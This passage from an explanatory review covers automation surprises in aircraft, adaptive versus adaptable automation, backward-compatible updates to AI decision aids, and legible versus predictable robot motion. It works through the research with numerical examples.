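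With the engines at idle, the aircraft could keep its target speed only by descending very fast. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. Sarter and Woods infer from the aircraft's behavior that the pilot did not know it was within the 200 feet, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or check the mode labels. Even if they are wrong about what he knew, the design problem remains, because the same turn of the knob could lead to different kinds of descent depending on a condition that the pilot had to remember or work out.

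### Why surprises persist

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Divergence measures the gaps in users' models. Weak feedback hides the altitude setting, or the 200-foot condition, from which a pilot with a good model could predict what the automation will do. Woods and Sarter add that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the movement of the aircraft, not from the displays. A pilot who notices a missed descent only after passing the point where it should have begun has less time to correct it.

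When Woods and Sarter discussed such breakdowns with designers, one reply was that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true, but a machine whose behavior has zero entropy can still surprise its crew to any degree. Evidence that it followed its rules therefore does not settle whether the crew could have predicted it. The crew's surprise does not show that the machine was at fault either, since better training might have prevented the surprise. Woods and Sarter attribute the failure to the coordination between pilot and automation rather than to either one alone. They found that skilled crews usually compensate for awkward designs, so most of these breakdowns have no serious consequences.

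Pilots also reported surprises on the A320, a later and more autonomous aircraft than the 737-300. Woods and Sarter (1997) collected these reports in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*. In a full-mission simulation of the A320, a more realistic test than the earlier trainer, Sarter and Woods (2000) found that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the A320's systems are more autonomous and more closely linked.

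It is harder to say how often surprises contribute to accidents. According to a secondary summary, Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a 2013 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration found that automation-related surprise was a factor in 23 percent of the accidents and 45 percent of the safety incidents it reviewed. Even if the summary is accurate, these figures cover only flights on which something had already gone wrong, and they do not show how often surprises occur on normal flights or how many of the accidents would have happened without the surprise.

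In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 to 86 percent across the events. A single score for how well pilots understand their automation would hide that spread. Explaining an event is easier in one respect than forecasting it, because the pilot already knows what the aircraft did.

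Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* recommends that pilots learn how the system interacts with its environment rather than the details of its engineering. For the descent that never starts, they need to know that the altitude set on the panel can keep the aircraft from descending, and to check it before the aircraft reaches the point where it should start down.

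## Whether adaptive automation must be less predictable

The rule about the altitude panel is the same on every flight, so a pilot who has learned it can rely on it. Adaptive automation is less constant because it changes its own behavior or its share of the work. Klein and colleagues suggested in 2004 that more adaptable agents may be less predictable. They added that the more a system takes the initiative in adapting to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator might be to adapt in return, because the system's changes are confusing.

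Charles Billings and David Woods had raised a related worry ten years earlier. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) quotes them as calling adaptive automation "a potentially serious threat" to the authority that pilots need to carry out their responsibility for safety. They were concerned with whether pilots could control the aircraft, rather than whether they could predict what it would do. The two are connected, since a pilot who doesn't know that the automation has taken over a task cannot take it back. But even a pilot who correctly predicts a takeover might have no means of stopping it.

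Klein and colleagues wrote only that adaptable agents "might" be less predictable. The stronger claim that such agents must be less predictable needs more support, and whether it is true depends on what the agent adapts to.

### What the machine adapts to

Designers of conventional automation decide in advance which tasks the machine will do. Adaptive automation can pass a task back and forth between pilot and machine during the flight. According to Prinzel, the aim is to automate a task only when it demands more than the pilot can handle, so that the pilot otherwise stays involved and keeps their skills.

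*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists what can trigger a change in adaptive automation: critical events, the operator's performance or physiology, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. In adaptable automation, the person decides when to make the change. Some cases fall in between. If a colleague notices that an operator is overloaded and hands one of the operator's tasks to the machine, some researchers call the automation adaptable, because the machine did not start the change.

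Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by how they modify their behavior and what triggers the changes. How well a person can forecast a system also depends on whether its rule stays the same. Adaptive cruise control slows down when the car ahead does, and that rule is the same every day. A driver who has learned the rule and can see the car ahead has most of what she needs to predict what the cruise control will do.

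Other machines respond to the operator. Prinzel describes experiments in which a computer estimated from people's brainwaves how engaged they were with a tracking task, and used the estimate to regulate their engagement. The rule may be fixed here too, but the operator cannot observe her own brainwaves. The machine's response also changes her work, which changes the signal it responds to.

A machine can also change its rule, by learning as it operates or through a software update. Suppose an update makes a car's automatic braking start later. A driver who has used the old version for a year now has a wrong model, and she trusts that model because of her experience. Adaptation to conditions the observer does not see makes behavior look more variable, which increases the entropy part of the previous section's measure of surprise. A changed rule instead increases the divergence between the driver's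 model and the machine, even if the new rule is no more complicated than the old.

### From more conditions to worse forecasts

The argument that adaptive automation must be less predictable can be written as four statements.

1. An adaptive agent's actions depend on more conditions than a fixed agent's do.
2. Operators cannot see or keep track of all those conditions.
3. They therefore forecast the agent's behavior less well.
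4. As a result, they stop fitting their own work to it.

The claim about conditions is nearly true by definition if one compares a machine with the same machine after someone has removed its ability to adapt. But extra conditions do not always make the machine harder to forecast. Suppose one car on a hilly road has a fixed throttle, and another has a cruise control that adjusts the throttle to hold 100 kilometers per hour. The fixed throttle is easier to forecast, but the passengers want to know their speed and arrival time, and they can forecast both far better with cruise control. The adaptation has moved the variability from the speed to the throttle. Adaptive machines are therefore not bound to be less predictable in every respect, and whether a particular adaptation helps depends on which behavior the partner has to plan around.

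Whether operators can track the conditions under which an aid adapts depends on the display as well as the machine. Suppose an aid takes over route planning in 20 percent of the minutes of a mission. An operator who knows only this rate has an average surprise of 0.72 bits per minute about whether the aid is planning. Now suppose a warning light comes on in 20 percent of the minutes, and the aid is planning in 80 percent of the minutes with the light on and in 5 percent of the others. For an operator who sees the light and knows these rates, the average surprise falls to 0.37 bits per minute. The light removes about half of the uncertainty without changing how much the aid adapts.

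Displays have limits, though. When an emergency triggers a change in the automation, the operator usually knows about the emergency already, but a change triggered by her brainwaves would need an explanation as well as an indicator light. Each extra signal also takes up attention that the automation was supposed to free. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that people cannot be aware of everything automation is doing, and why, if it is to save them any mental work. The operator needs to know the few conditions that best predict what the machine will do next, and designers have to work out which those are.

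Even an operator who cannot see the conditions may be able to predict what an agent will do from its goal. The flight computer that deleted the altitude limits was rigid, and the pilot would have found it easier to predict a copilot who adapted to the new runway with the purpose of the limits in mind. In unusual situations, an agent that serves a known purpose may be easier to predict than one that follows a fixed procedure, because people can work out what the purpose calls for even if they haven't seen the situation before.

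This works only if the observer knows the goal, the agent is good at pursuing it and there are few good ways to reach it. If five routes are equally good, an observer who knows a robot's destination has only a one-in-five chance of guessing its route. A worker who needs to keep out of the robot's way would prefer that it always take the same route.

Partners may also become easier to predict as they adjust to each other. An assistant that learns how its user likes her calendar arranged will increasingly do what she would have done, so she can predict its choices by asking herself what she would do. But mutual adaptation can also fail. Suppose Ana and Ben meet every week at a station with two exits, and one week Ana goes to the north exit and Ben to the south. If only Ben switches exits the next week, they meet. If both switch, they miss each other again, and they will keep doing so as long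 as both follow that rule. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, they have a one-in-two chance of meeting each week. An operator who stops adapting to an adaptive machine may therefore be choosing sensibly, since the machine can then converge on the operator's steady behavior.

That also weakens the argument's last claim, that operators stop fitting their work to the machine because they forecast it less well. Whether they should stop depends on how much harm a wrong forecast does. Setting off early is worthwhile for Ana if her forecasts of Ben are more than 80 percent accurate. If Ben becomes more flexible and her accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent, she should still set off early, but at 75 percent she should wait.

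### Adaptive and adaptable automation compared

With adaptable automation, the operator makes the change herself, so she knows when it will happen. She may still be wrong about what it does, as the Bangalore crew apparently were when turning the altitude knob put their aircraft into open descent.

Letting the operator decide when the automation changes also gives her another job. Prinzel quotes William Rouse's 1988 argument that the aid will probably have to start the change itself, because the person who needs help is already overloaded. The main difficulty with leaving the decision to the operator is that she would have to notice that she needs help, choose it and set it up when she has the least time.

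One experiment assigned 36 people to three forms of automation in a simulation of a highly automated industrial process. In the first, certain events changed the automation's share of the work. In the second, the participant's performance changed it. In the third, participants changed it themselves. After three hours of training, everyone worked for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet.

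No form had a clear advantage in performance. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and reported more confidence in their own abilities than people in the two adaptive groups. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other groups. This could be because they found it hard to tell when their own performance would trigger a change, or they may have disliked being judged by a machine. The main results covered performance and how people felt, but not whether people could predict what the automation would do, so they don't show which explanation is right. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed modest differences in performance.

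A second experiment with the same kind of simulation had 60 participants, all of whom controlled the automation themselves. Some could change it whenever they liked, some were prompted to consider a change, and some had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise. The measures were performance, bodily responses and participants' own reports, which again show whether operators coped but not how well they predicted the machine.

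Studies of unmanned vehicles are more favorable to adaptive automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, support its use for operators who supervise several air and ground vehicles at once. In one simulated reconnaissance mission, the operator identified targets from the air, planned a ground vehicle's route, handled messages that included questions about the situation, and watched a display for changes. These tasks test whether the operator is keeping up with the mission, but she could do well on all of them without knowing when the aid would step in. The measures have not changed much since then. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, examine transparency and the handoff of control through their effects on workload, situational awareness and trust.

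Designers of ordinary software face the same choice. In 2004 Findlater and McGrenere compared fixed menus, menus that users could customize and adaptive menus that rearranged themselves. Users generally preferred the customizable menus to the adaptive ones, and the adaptive menus were not faster than either of the others. Evidence also suggests that users rarely customize software when they can, so a customizable interface may in practice stay fixed.

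Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, separately varied the predictability and accuracy of an adaptive toolbar to study how much unpredictability matters. Participants looked for buttons in pop-up menus while a separate toolbar of eight buttons changed its contents, replacing at most one button at a time. A more accurate toolbar more often contained the button they needed. Greater predictability and greater accuracy both made participants considerably more satisfied. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the toolbar more.

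So people may keep using an adaptive system whose changes are hard to foresee if it is right often enough. The experiment made this easy, since a participant who guessed wrong lost only the time it took to glance at the toolbar. The consequences can be much worse for a pilot who wrongly expects the automation to start a descent.

### Updates that raise accuracy and hurt the team

The clearest evidence that changing a machine can harm the person who works with it comes from software updates. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies people who receive a program's recommendation and then decide whether to accept it. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, opens with the example of a doctor whose program predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether a discharged patient will return to the hospital. After a year, she has learned that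 she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions with the more accurate program.

To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues hired people online to play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. A program called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. A player who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. She could instead pay for a certain answer, for no net gain or loss. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a player who always accepted would average zero. The true answers were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves. They could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as all the blue squares.

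Each player judged 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent after the 75th. For some players, its mistakes followed the same pattern as before. For others, the pattern narrowed, for instance from all blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors. For a third group, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. This group earned less than they would have with no update, while the update without new errors raised earnings.

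An update that makes a program more accurate can still cost its user money, as the game's prices show. A player who knows Marvin's original pattern accepts its answer on the 80 percent of objects it gets right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the update cuts Marvin's errors to 15 percent of objects, all of them ones it used to get right. If she keeps to her old rule, she accepts a right answer on 65 percent of objects and a wrong one on 15 percent, and her average falls to 0.2 cents. Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn 3.4 cents. Compared with no update, she loses 3 cents on each object she judges by the old rule and gains only 0.2 cents on each one she judges by the new rule. With 75 objects left, she ends up behind if she needs more than four of them to learn the new pattern.

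Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty for errors to imitate decisions with serious consequences. A smaller penalty would give players more time to learn. Still, this experiment comes closer to measuring how well people forecast a machine's behavior than the comparisons of adaptive and adaptable automation do. Players had no skill in the task to rely on, so their earnings depended on how well they could tell when Marvin would be wrong. But the experiment tested a single update, not a machine that keeps learning.

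The researchers call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it was right. A developer with many users cannot know what each of them trusts, so the researchers also defined a score that doesn't depend on the user:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

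They computed the compatibility score for three prediction problems: whether a convict will commit another crime, whether a hospital patient will die, and whether a borrower will fail to repay. For each, they trained one program on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using two common types of model. The second program performed better in all six comparisons, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the second program got wrong 60 percent of the cases the first had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so an ordinary update may be less disruptive than these scores suggest.

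Compatibility can be added to the training. A learning program normally adjusts itself to minimize a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

The developer chooses λ, and a higher value penalizes new errors more heavily. When the researchers varied λ, they found that developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more.

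*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by fitting the update to each user. In one set of results, the "users" were six groups in a dataset, such as husbands and unmarried people. The best personalized version improved the trade-off by 4 to 60 percent, depending on the group, but some other versions made it worse for some groups. Nobody worked with the updated programs in this test, so it shows that personalization can preserve more correct answers, but not that users would notice or benefit.

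Compatibility also covers only part of what a user might want to predict. An update that corrects old mistakes without adding new ones has a perfect compatibility score, but a player who still pays for a guaranteed answer on every blue square will waste effort until she learns that Marvin now gets most of them right. This harms her less than new errors would, but she would still benefit from being told about the change.

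### Delegating within limits

Another approach lets the machine adapt only within limits its user has set. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose that people delegate to automation as a supervisor delegates to human staff, with instructions as detailed as the occasion requires. In this form of adaptable automation, the person can specify much more than whether the machine is on or off.

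Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes how a supervisor of unmanned military vehicles might do this. The supervisor can state a goal, prescribe a plan, forbid or require certain actions or situations, or set priorities among outcomes. The software has to comply or, except in the case of priorities, report that it cannot. A "playbook" makes the instructions quick to give, much as a coach can call a play that the team already knows.

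In Miller's prototype for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions, the supervisor might choose a play called "airfield denial." The software already models that task as a flight in, an attack and a flight out. She must add the target, the home base, and the points where the aircraft assemble and meet again. She can then either specify further details, such as whether the aircraft approach in formation, or leave the rest to the planning software. If the target is beyond the aircraft's range, the software reports that no plan will work. She could plan a mission for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

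The supervisor has less to predict when she gives the software instructions. Suppose the software has to choose among four routes, two formations and two altitudes, which makes 16 possible plans. If she considers them all equally likely, she faces 4 bits of uncertainty, and prescribing the route removes 2 of them. She can prescribe the choices that affect her other work and leave the rest to the software.

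This partly answers Rouse's objection, because calling a play takes little time even for a busy operator. Reviewing a plan before the machine carries it out takes longer but shows the operator more of what will happen, and some language-model agents offer a similar preview. The evidence for delegation is weaker than the arguments for it. Miller wrote that neither of the two systems he described was complete, and Miller and Parasuraman support their claim that delegation keeps workload manageable with a prototype and a scenario of its use.

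Delegation also requires the supervisor to know what her subordinate can do. A software update can make that knowledge outdated, as it did for the doctor with the elderly patients.

A supervisor who cannot foresee the situations a machine will meet has to give instructions that cover many of them. Klein and colleagues suggest policies, which are rules that limit an agent's behavior without changes to its code. People can tighten these rules for an agent they consider less competent, which makes it more predictable in the actions the rules govern. Miller uses "policy" to mean a statement of how good or bad various outcomes would be. In one of his systems, commanders set priorities for messages on a battlefield network, and the software used them to divide up the available capacity. People can rule out in advance any action that a rule forbids, but a ranking of outcomes shows them only what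 the machine is trying to achieve, and they still have to infer what it will do.

Even a strict rule helps people predict what automation will do only if they remember the rule. The 737's altitude panel, for example, sets a strict limit, but it still surprised pilots who had forgotten the setting.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argues that designers go wrong earlier, by first deciding how independent the machine should be. Many designers use a ten-step scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the person. Prinzel reports a consensus that adaptive automation can operate anywhere from level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few, to level 9, where it acts and decides for itself whether to inform anyone. An operator who is told that a machine has moved from level 5 to level 7 has some idea of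 who starts an action, but doesn't know which action to expect.

Johnson and colleagues instead list what each partner depends on the other for. When a computer chooses an action and a person can veto it, the person may need to know how the computer ranked the options, why it chose this one, how confident it is and how far the work has progressed. The computer may need the person's preferences and any limits on what it may do. Much of this information would help the partners predict each other, but a scale that describes only the machine's independence omits it.

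In the 2014 version of coactive design, designers ask, for each dependency, to what extent the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct each other. When the aid takes over route planning, an operator who has to finish a message first might need only ten seconds' warning. An operator who is guiding a vehicle along the old route would also need to know which route the aid will choose and have a way to refuse it.

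## Legible motion and predictable motion in robots

An operator can look at a display to see which route an aid will choose, but a person clearing a table beside a robot arm often has to infer what the arm will do from its movement alone. If two objects are left and the arm starts moving toward them, she has to work out which one it is reaching for before she can safely take the other.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argue in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that predictable motion, which matches what people expect, is different from legible motion, which makes the robot's intentions clear, and that the two properties often conflict. Many roboticists had assumed that predictable motion would also be legible. When a robot arm is about to pick up one of two objects that stand close together, people expect it to reach straight for its target, but for most of the way that movement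 could almost as easily be a reach for the other object. If the arm swings out to one side, its target becomes obvious sooner, although nobody expected the swing.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines legible motion and predictable motion for a robot that moves from a starting position to one of several possible goals.

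- A movement is legible if someone watching it can tell early, and with confidence, which goal the robot is heading for.
- A movement is predictable if it matches "what an observer would expect, given the goal".

The distinction between legible and predictable motion draws on work by the psychologists Csibra and Gergely. Legibility depends on inferring the goal from the action, as when someone sees a man pour coffee beans into a grinder and infers that he wants coffee. Predictability depends on inferring the action from the goal, as when someone who already knows that the man wants coffee expects him to pour beans into the grinder.

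Handwriting shows the same difference. People make some effort to write legibly for others but scribble in their diaries. A friend who opened a diary and found careful lettering could read it easily but would be surprised by it.

Predictable motion is also legible when the scene leaves no doubt about the goal. If there is only one bottle on the table, the expected reach reveals the target at once. When the movement seen so far fits more than one goal, it can be predictable without being legible.

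### From cost to probability

To plan such movements, a robot needs an observer model, which represents what the person watching expects and infers. Dragan and Srinivasa base theirs on the principle of rational action, which holds that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. Infants show surprise when an action does not fit its apparent goal, and researchers have found that people also expect robots to act efficiently.

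A cost function *C* represents what the observer regards as efficient. *C*[ξ] is the cost of a complete movement ξ (the Greek letter xi), and the most predictable movement is the one with the lowest cost. Every movement gets a score:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*[ξ])

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The score runs from 0 to 1, and each additional unit of cost reduces it to 37 percent of its previous value. The observer can therefore expect a slightly wasteful movement but finds very wasteful ones unlikely. *C* describes the observer's idea of efficiency, which may differ from what the robot's controller minimizes.

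Legibility takes more work to model because the observer sees only the movement from the start *S* to the current position *Q* and has to infer which goal *G* the robot is moving toward. Dragan and Srinivasa derive a probability from the cost function in five steps.

1. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal from P(*G*), its probability before the robot moved, and the probability of the movement so far given that goal.
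2. The probability of the movement so far, given *G*, is the share of all movements from *S* to *G* that begin in this way.
3. Each movement counts toward that share in proportion to exp(−*C*), so very costly ones hardly matter.
4. The cost of a whole movement is the cost of the part already made plus the cost of the rest.
5. The cheapest way to finish stands in for all the possible ways to finish.

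The result is

P(*G* | *S*→*Q*) = (1/*Z*) × [exp(−*C*[*S*→*Q*] − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*))] × P(*G*)

*C*[*S*→*Q*] is the cost of the movement so far. *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*) and *V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*) are the lowest possible costs of reaching *G* from the current position and from the start. *Z* makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The part in square brackets equals exp(−detour), where the detour is the extra cost of reaching *G* by way of the movement so far instead of by the best route. The observer favors the goal with the smallest detour.

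The fifth step is an approximation that works well when *C* is quadratic, because it then introduces only a constant factor, which cancels out. In most of their examples, Dragan and Srinivasa use the quadratic cost *C*[ξ] = ½∫ξ′(*t*)² d*t*, where ξ′(*t*) is the velocity at time *t*. This cost makes a direct reach the most predictable movement.

### A worked example

This example uses path length as the cost because lengths are easy to check by hand. Path length is not a quadratic cost, so the numbers only illustrate the formula. Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0,0) and an observer considers two objects, at (−1,4) and (1,4), equally likely targets. Each object is 4.123 units from the start, and the robot is going to pick up the one on the right.

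If the hand goes straight to the right-hand object, it is at (0.5,2) halfway. It has made no detour, so that object's weight is exp(0) = 1. Reaching the left-hand object through this point would take 2.062 + 2.500 = 4.562 units, a detour of 0.439, so its weight is exp(−0.439) = 0.645. The observer gives the right-hand object a probability of 1/(1 + 0.645), or about 61 percent.

Suppose the hand bends outward through (1.5,2). This is a detour of 0.439 on the way to the right-hand object and 1.579 on the way to the left-hand one. The weights are 0.645 and 0.206, so the probability that the hand is reaching for the right-hand object rises to 0.645/0.851, or about 76 percent. The bent path is 11 percent longer than the straight one, and an observer who knew the goal would find it less predictable, with a score 0.645 times that of the straight path.

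The table gives the probability of the right-hand object at successive heights of the hand.

| Height of the hand | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 61% |
| 2 | 61% | 76% |
| 3 | 73% | 81% |
| 4 (at the object) | 88% | 88% |

The legibility score combines such probabilities into one number:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(*G*\* | *S*→ξ(*t*)) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

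*G*\* is the robot's actual goal, ξ(*t*) is its position at time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is a weight such as *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. The score is thus the average probability of the actual goal over the movement, with more weight on early moments. If the hand rises at a steady rate on both paths, the straight path scores 0.58 and the bent path 0.65.

A partner can act once the probability is high enough for her. If she needs to be 70 percent sure before reaching for the other object, she can start after 40 percent of the bent movement but has to wait for 70 percent of the straight one. If she needs to be 90 percent sure, neither path is enough. The model's observer never gets beyond 88 percent, even when the hand has arrived, because the formula considers only costs and the other object is just 2 units away.

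The result also depends on scale. Dragan and Srinivasa note that legibility is harder to achieve when reaching for something closer. Halving every distance in the example lowers the probability halfway along the straight path to 55 percent, and multiplying every distance by ten raises it to 99 percent. Changing the unit of measurement has the same effect as changing the distances, so a designer has to decide how much a one-centimeter detour matters to the observer.

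The observer's prior expectations also matter. Someone who believes that the robot cannot lift the heavier object will give that object a low P(*G*) from the start. If the observer initially thought the left-hand object three times as likely to be the goal, the probability of the right-hand one at the halfway point would be only 34 percent on the straight path and 51 percent on the bent path.

### A test with three characters

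Dragan and colleagues tested whether the conflict between the two properties also appears with real observers. They made videos of three characters reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a simulated point robot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human whose head they cropped out so that viewers could not follow the person's gaze. Each character had one movement that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility. HERB's more predictable movement scored 0.54 on predictability and 0.63 on legibility, while its more legible movement scored 0.42 on predictability and 0.67 on legibility.

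They recruited 432 people online and measured predictability and legibility with separate groups. For predictability, they told participants the goal and had them imagine and draw the movement they expected. Participants then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. For legibility, participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object the character was reaching for. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored 0.

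The results weakly supported the distinction between legible and predictable movements. Legible movements had an average legibility score of 6.75, compared with 5.73 for predictable ones (p = .019). Guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. Participants rated the predictable movements 0.8 points closer to what they had expected (p < .001). In both cases, the type of movement accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores, far less than other differences, such as those between viewers.

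Scoring every wrong answer as 0 assumes the person would have stayed wrong to the end. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the probability of a correct guess at each moment, assuming it started at one half and ended at 1. The legible movement did better throughout. The advantage was smaller for the human character, whose viewers were accurate but answered late. Dragan and Srinivasa think people expect a human to move in particular ways and lose confidence at small departures from them.

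The predictability result did not hold for HERB, whose legible movement matched viewers' expectations at least as well as the movement meant to be predictable. When viewers drew the motion they expected from HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew curves like the legible movement. For the point robot, they mostly drew straight lines. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the human character as a success, but the p-value printed for that comparison is 0.28, which would not support the claim and may be a misprint. The test across all three characters is therefore safer evidence.

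To find out what had gone wrong with HERB, the researchers asked five people with no technical background how they expected it to reach for the object, and why. All five imagined a different movement.

- One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, so it would come in from the right.
- Another also expected it to come from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a human.
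- One thought the arm was not flexible enough for a natural reach and would move one joint at a time, along two straight segments.
- One expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better.
- One expected it to push against the other object and use it as a prop.

The cost function was therefore wrong for HERB, and no single replacement would have suited all five people. The legible movement still helped viewers guess HERB's target, probably because a predictable movement must match the one a viewer imagines, while a legible movement only has to fit one goal better than the other. Swinging away from the wrong object does that under many different ideas of efficiency.

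Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn an observer's cost function from movements the observer demonstrates, though such methods were hard to apply to arms with many joints. They also suggest familiarization, in which people learn what to expect from the robot.

### How far to exaggerate

A program can use a legibility score to search for the most legible movement. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) starts from the most predictable path and changes it in small steps, each of which increases the score. The program produced exaggerated movements, like those animators use to make a character's intentions clear, although it had not been programmed to exaggerate.

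When the goals are closer together, the program has to exaggerate more, bending the path further from the expected one. To make the goal clear, the legible path may pass much closer to an obstacle than people would expect. The search can also get stuck at a path that is better than any slight variation of it but not the best overall.

Another problem with the search is that it can make the movement arbitrarily unpredictable. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two goals and the quadratic cost, bending the path further always improves the score. In the worked example, longer paths also score higher. A path through (3,2) is 56 percent longer than the straight path and brings the probability at the halfway point to 84 percent. A path through (10,2) brings it to almost 88 percent, but is nearly five times as long as the straight path, and anyone watching would think the robot had broken down.

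The observer in the model has to choose between the listed goals. A real observer can conclude that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the search to movements that are predictable enough for the model to apply:

maximize legibility(ξ) subject to *C*[ξ] ≤ β

β is the highest cost the planner may accept, and the movements within this limit form a "trust region". In the worked example, a limit of 4.5 would rule out the path through (1.5,2), whose length is 4.56, but allow a path with a gentler bend.

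To test the idea, they showed people videos of a point robot heading for one of two goals, with the limit set at one of seven levels. The lowest allowed only the predictable path, and the others ran from 10 to 320, doubling each time. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it when confident of the goal. Of the 320 people recruited, 297 gave usable answers.

The limit significantly affected the timed score (p < .001) and accounted for about 20 percent of its variation, ten times as much as the choice of movement did in the earlier study. Legibility peaked at a limit of 40. Every movement with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one.

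Dragan and Srinivasa had also expected legibility to fall when the limit became too loose, but the timed score did not fall significantly. Still, at a limit of 320, most people either guessed very early or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing in a way the timed score did not reflect.

They therefore showed 90 more people the first half of a movement, with the limit at its lowest level, at 40, or at 320. Each person guessed the goal, rated their confidence, and said how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, counted as negative when the answer was wrong, differed across the three groups (p = .03) and was highest at 40. The 320 group believed much more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal. The p-value printed for one comparison of confidence is 0.45, but the test statistic beside it corresponds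 to a p-value of about 0.02, so the test across all three groups is better evidence.

Some people believed in "neither goal", which suggests that the formula should allow for other purposes. Suppose the observer in the worked example also considers some other purpose, which could produce any path, and gives it a fixed weight of 0.135, the same as a detour of 2 units. Halfway along, the right-hand object now has a probability of 56 percent on the straight path, 65 percent on the path through (1.5,2) and 39 percent on the path through (3,2), where the other purpose has 53 percent. Legibility now rises and then falls as the detour grows, without a separate limit on cost. Dragan and Srinivasa note that their trust region keeps the planner away from cases where the model works badly but does not repair the model.

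The best limit, 40, applies to one simple scene and one cost function. A real robot would need a different limit for each situation, and the paper does not explain how to find it.

### Straight paths and pointing hands

The studies described so far used videos with two possible targets. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had 30 people sit in front of a real two-armed Baxter robot and a row of 15 cups, ten of which the robot could reach for. As the robot moved, each person turned a pointer toward the cup they thought it was heading for. The researchers measured when the pointer settled on the right cup, or within one or two cups of it.

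They compared five kinds of movement, all lasting 8 seconds:

- a straight path of the hand, with the hand pointing at the target
- an exaggerated curve, with the hand pointing at the target
- a straight path, with the hand pointing down
- a path that brought the hand over the target from above, pointing down
- the shortest path for the robot's joints

People generally recognized the target soonest when the hand moved straight and pointed at it. The exaggerated curve came second, but pairwise tests found no significant difference between it and the straight path. Exaggeration therefore did not help, but there was no clear evidence that it did harm.

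The direction of the hand had a clearer effect. The straight path with a pointing hand did better than the same path with the hand pointing down, both in reaching the right cup and in coming within one cup of it. A cost function that covers only the path of the hand would treat the two movements as equal. People were slowest with the path that was shortest for the joints, especially early in the movement. Such a path is efficient for the robot's motors but may look roundabout to someone watching its hand. People improved with practice, but this path was still among the hardest to read after 100 trials.

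Dragan and Srinivasa's formula can account for part of this. They found that when a target has others on both sides, the most legible path to it is the predictable one, because any bend suggests one of the neighbors. If a third object is added to the worked example at (3,4), and all three are equally likely at the start, the observer gives the robot's actual target a probability of 41 percent halfway along the straight path. On the bent path, the point (1.5,2) lies on the line to the third object, so the observer there gives that object 54 percent and the actual target only 35. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a curved path among many targets is more likely to confuse people.

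Bodden, Rakita and colleagues also compared movements that designers had made for people to watch (*Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, 2016). According to a later summary by other researchers, they found no single best kind, and simple or straight movements could be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

### Cues from human reaching

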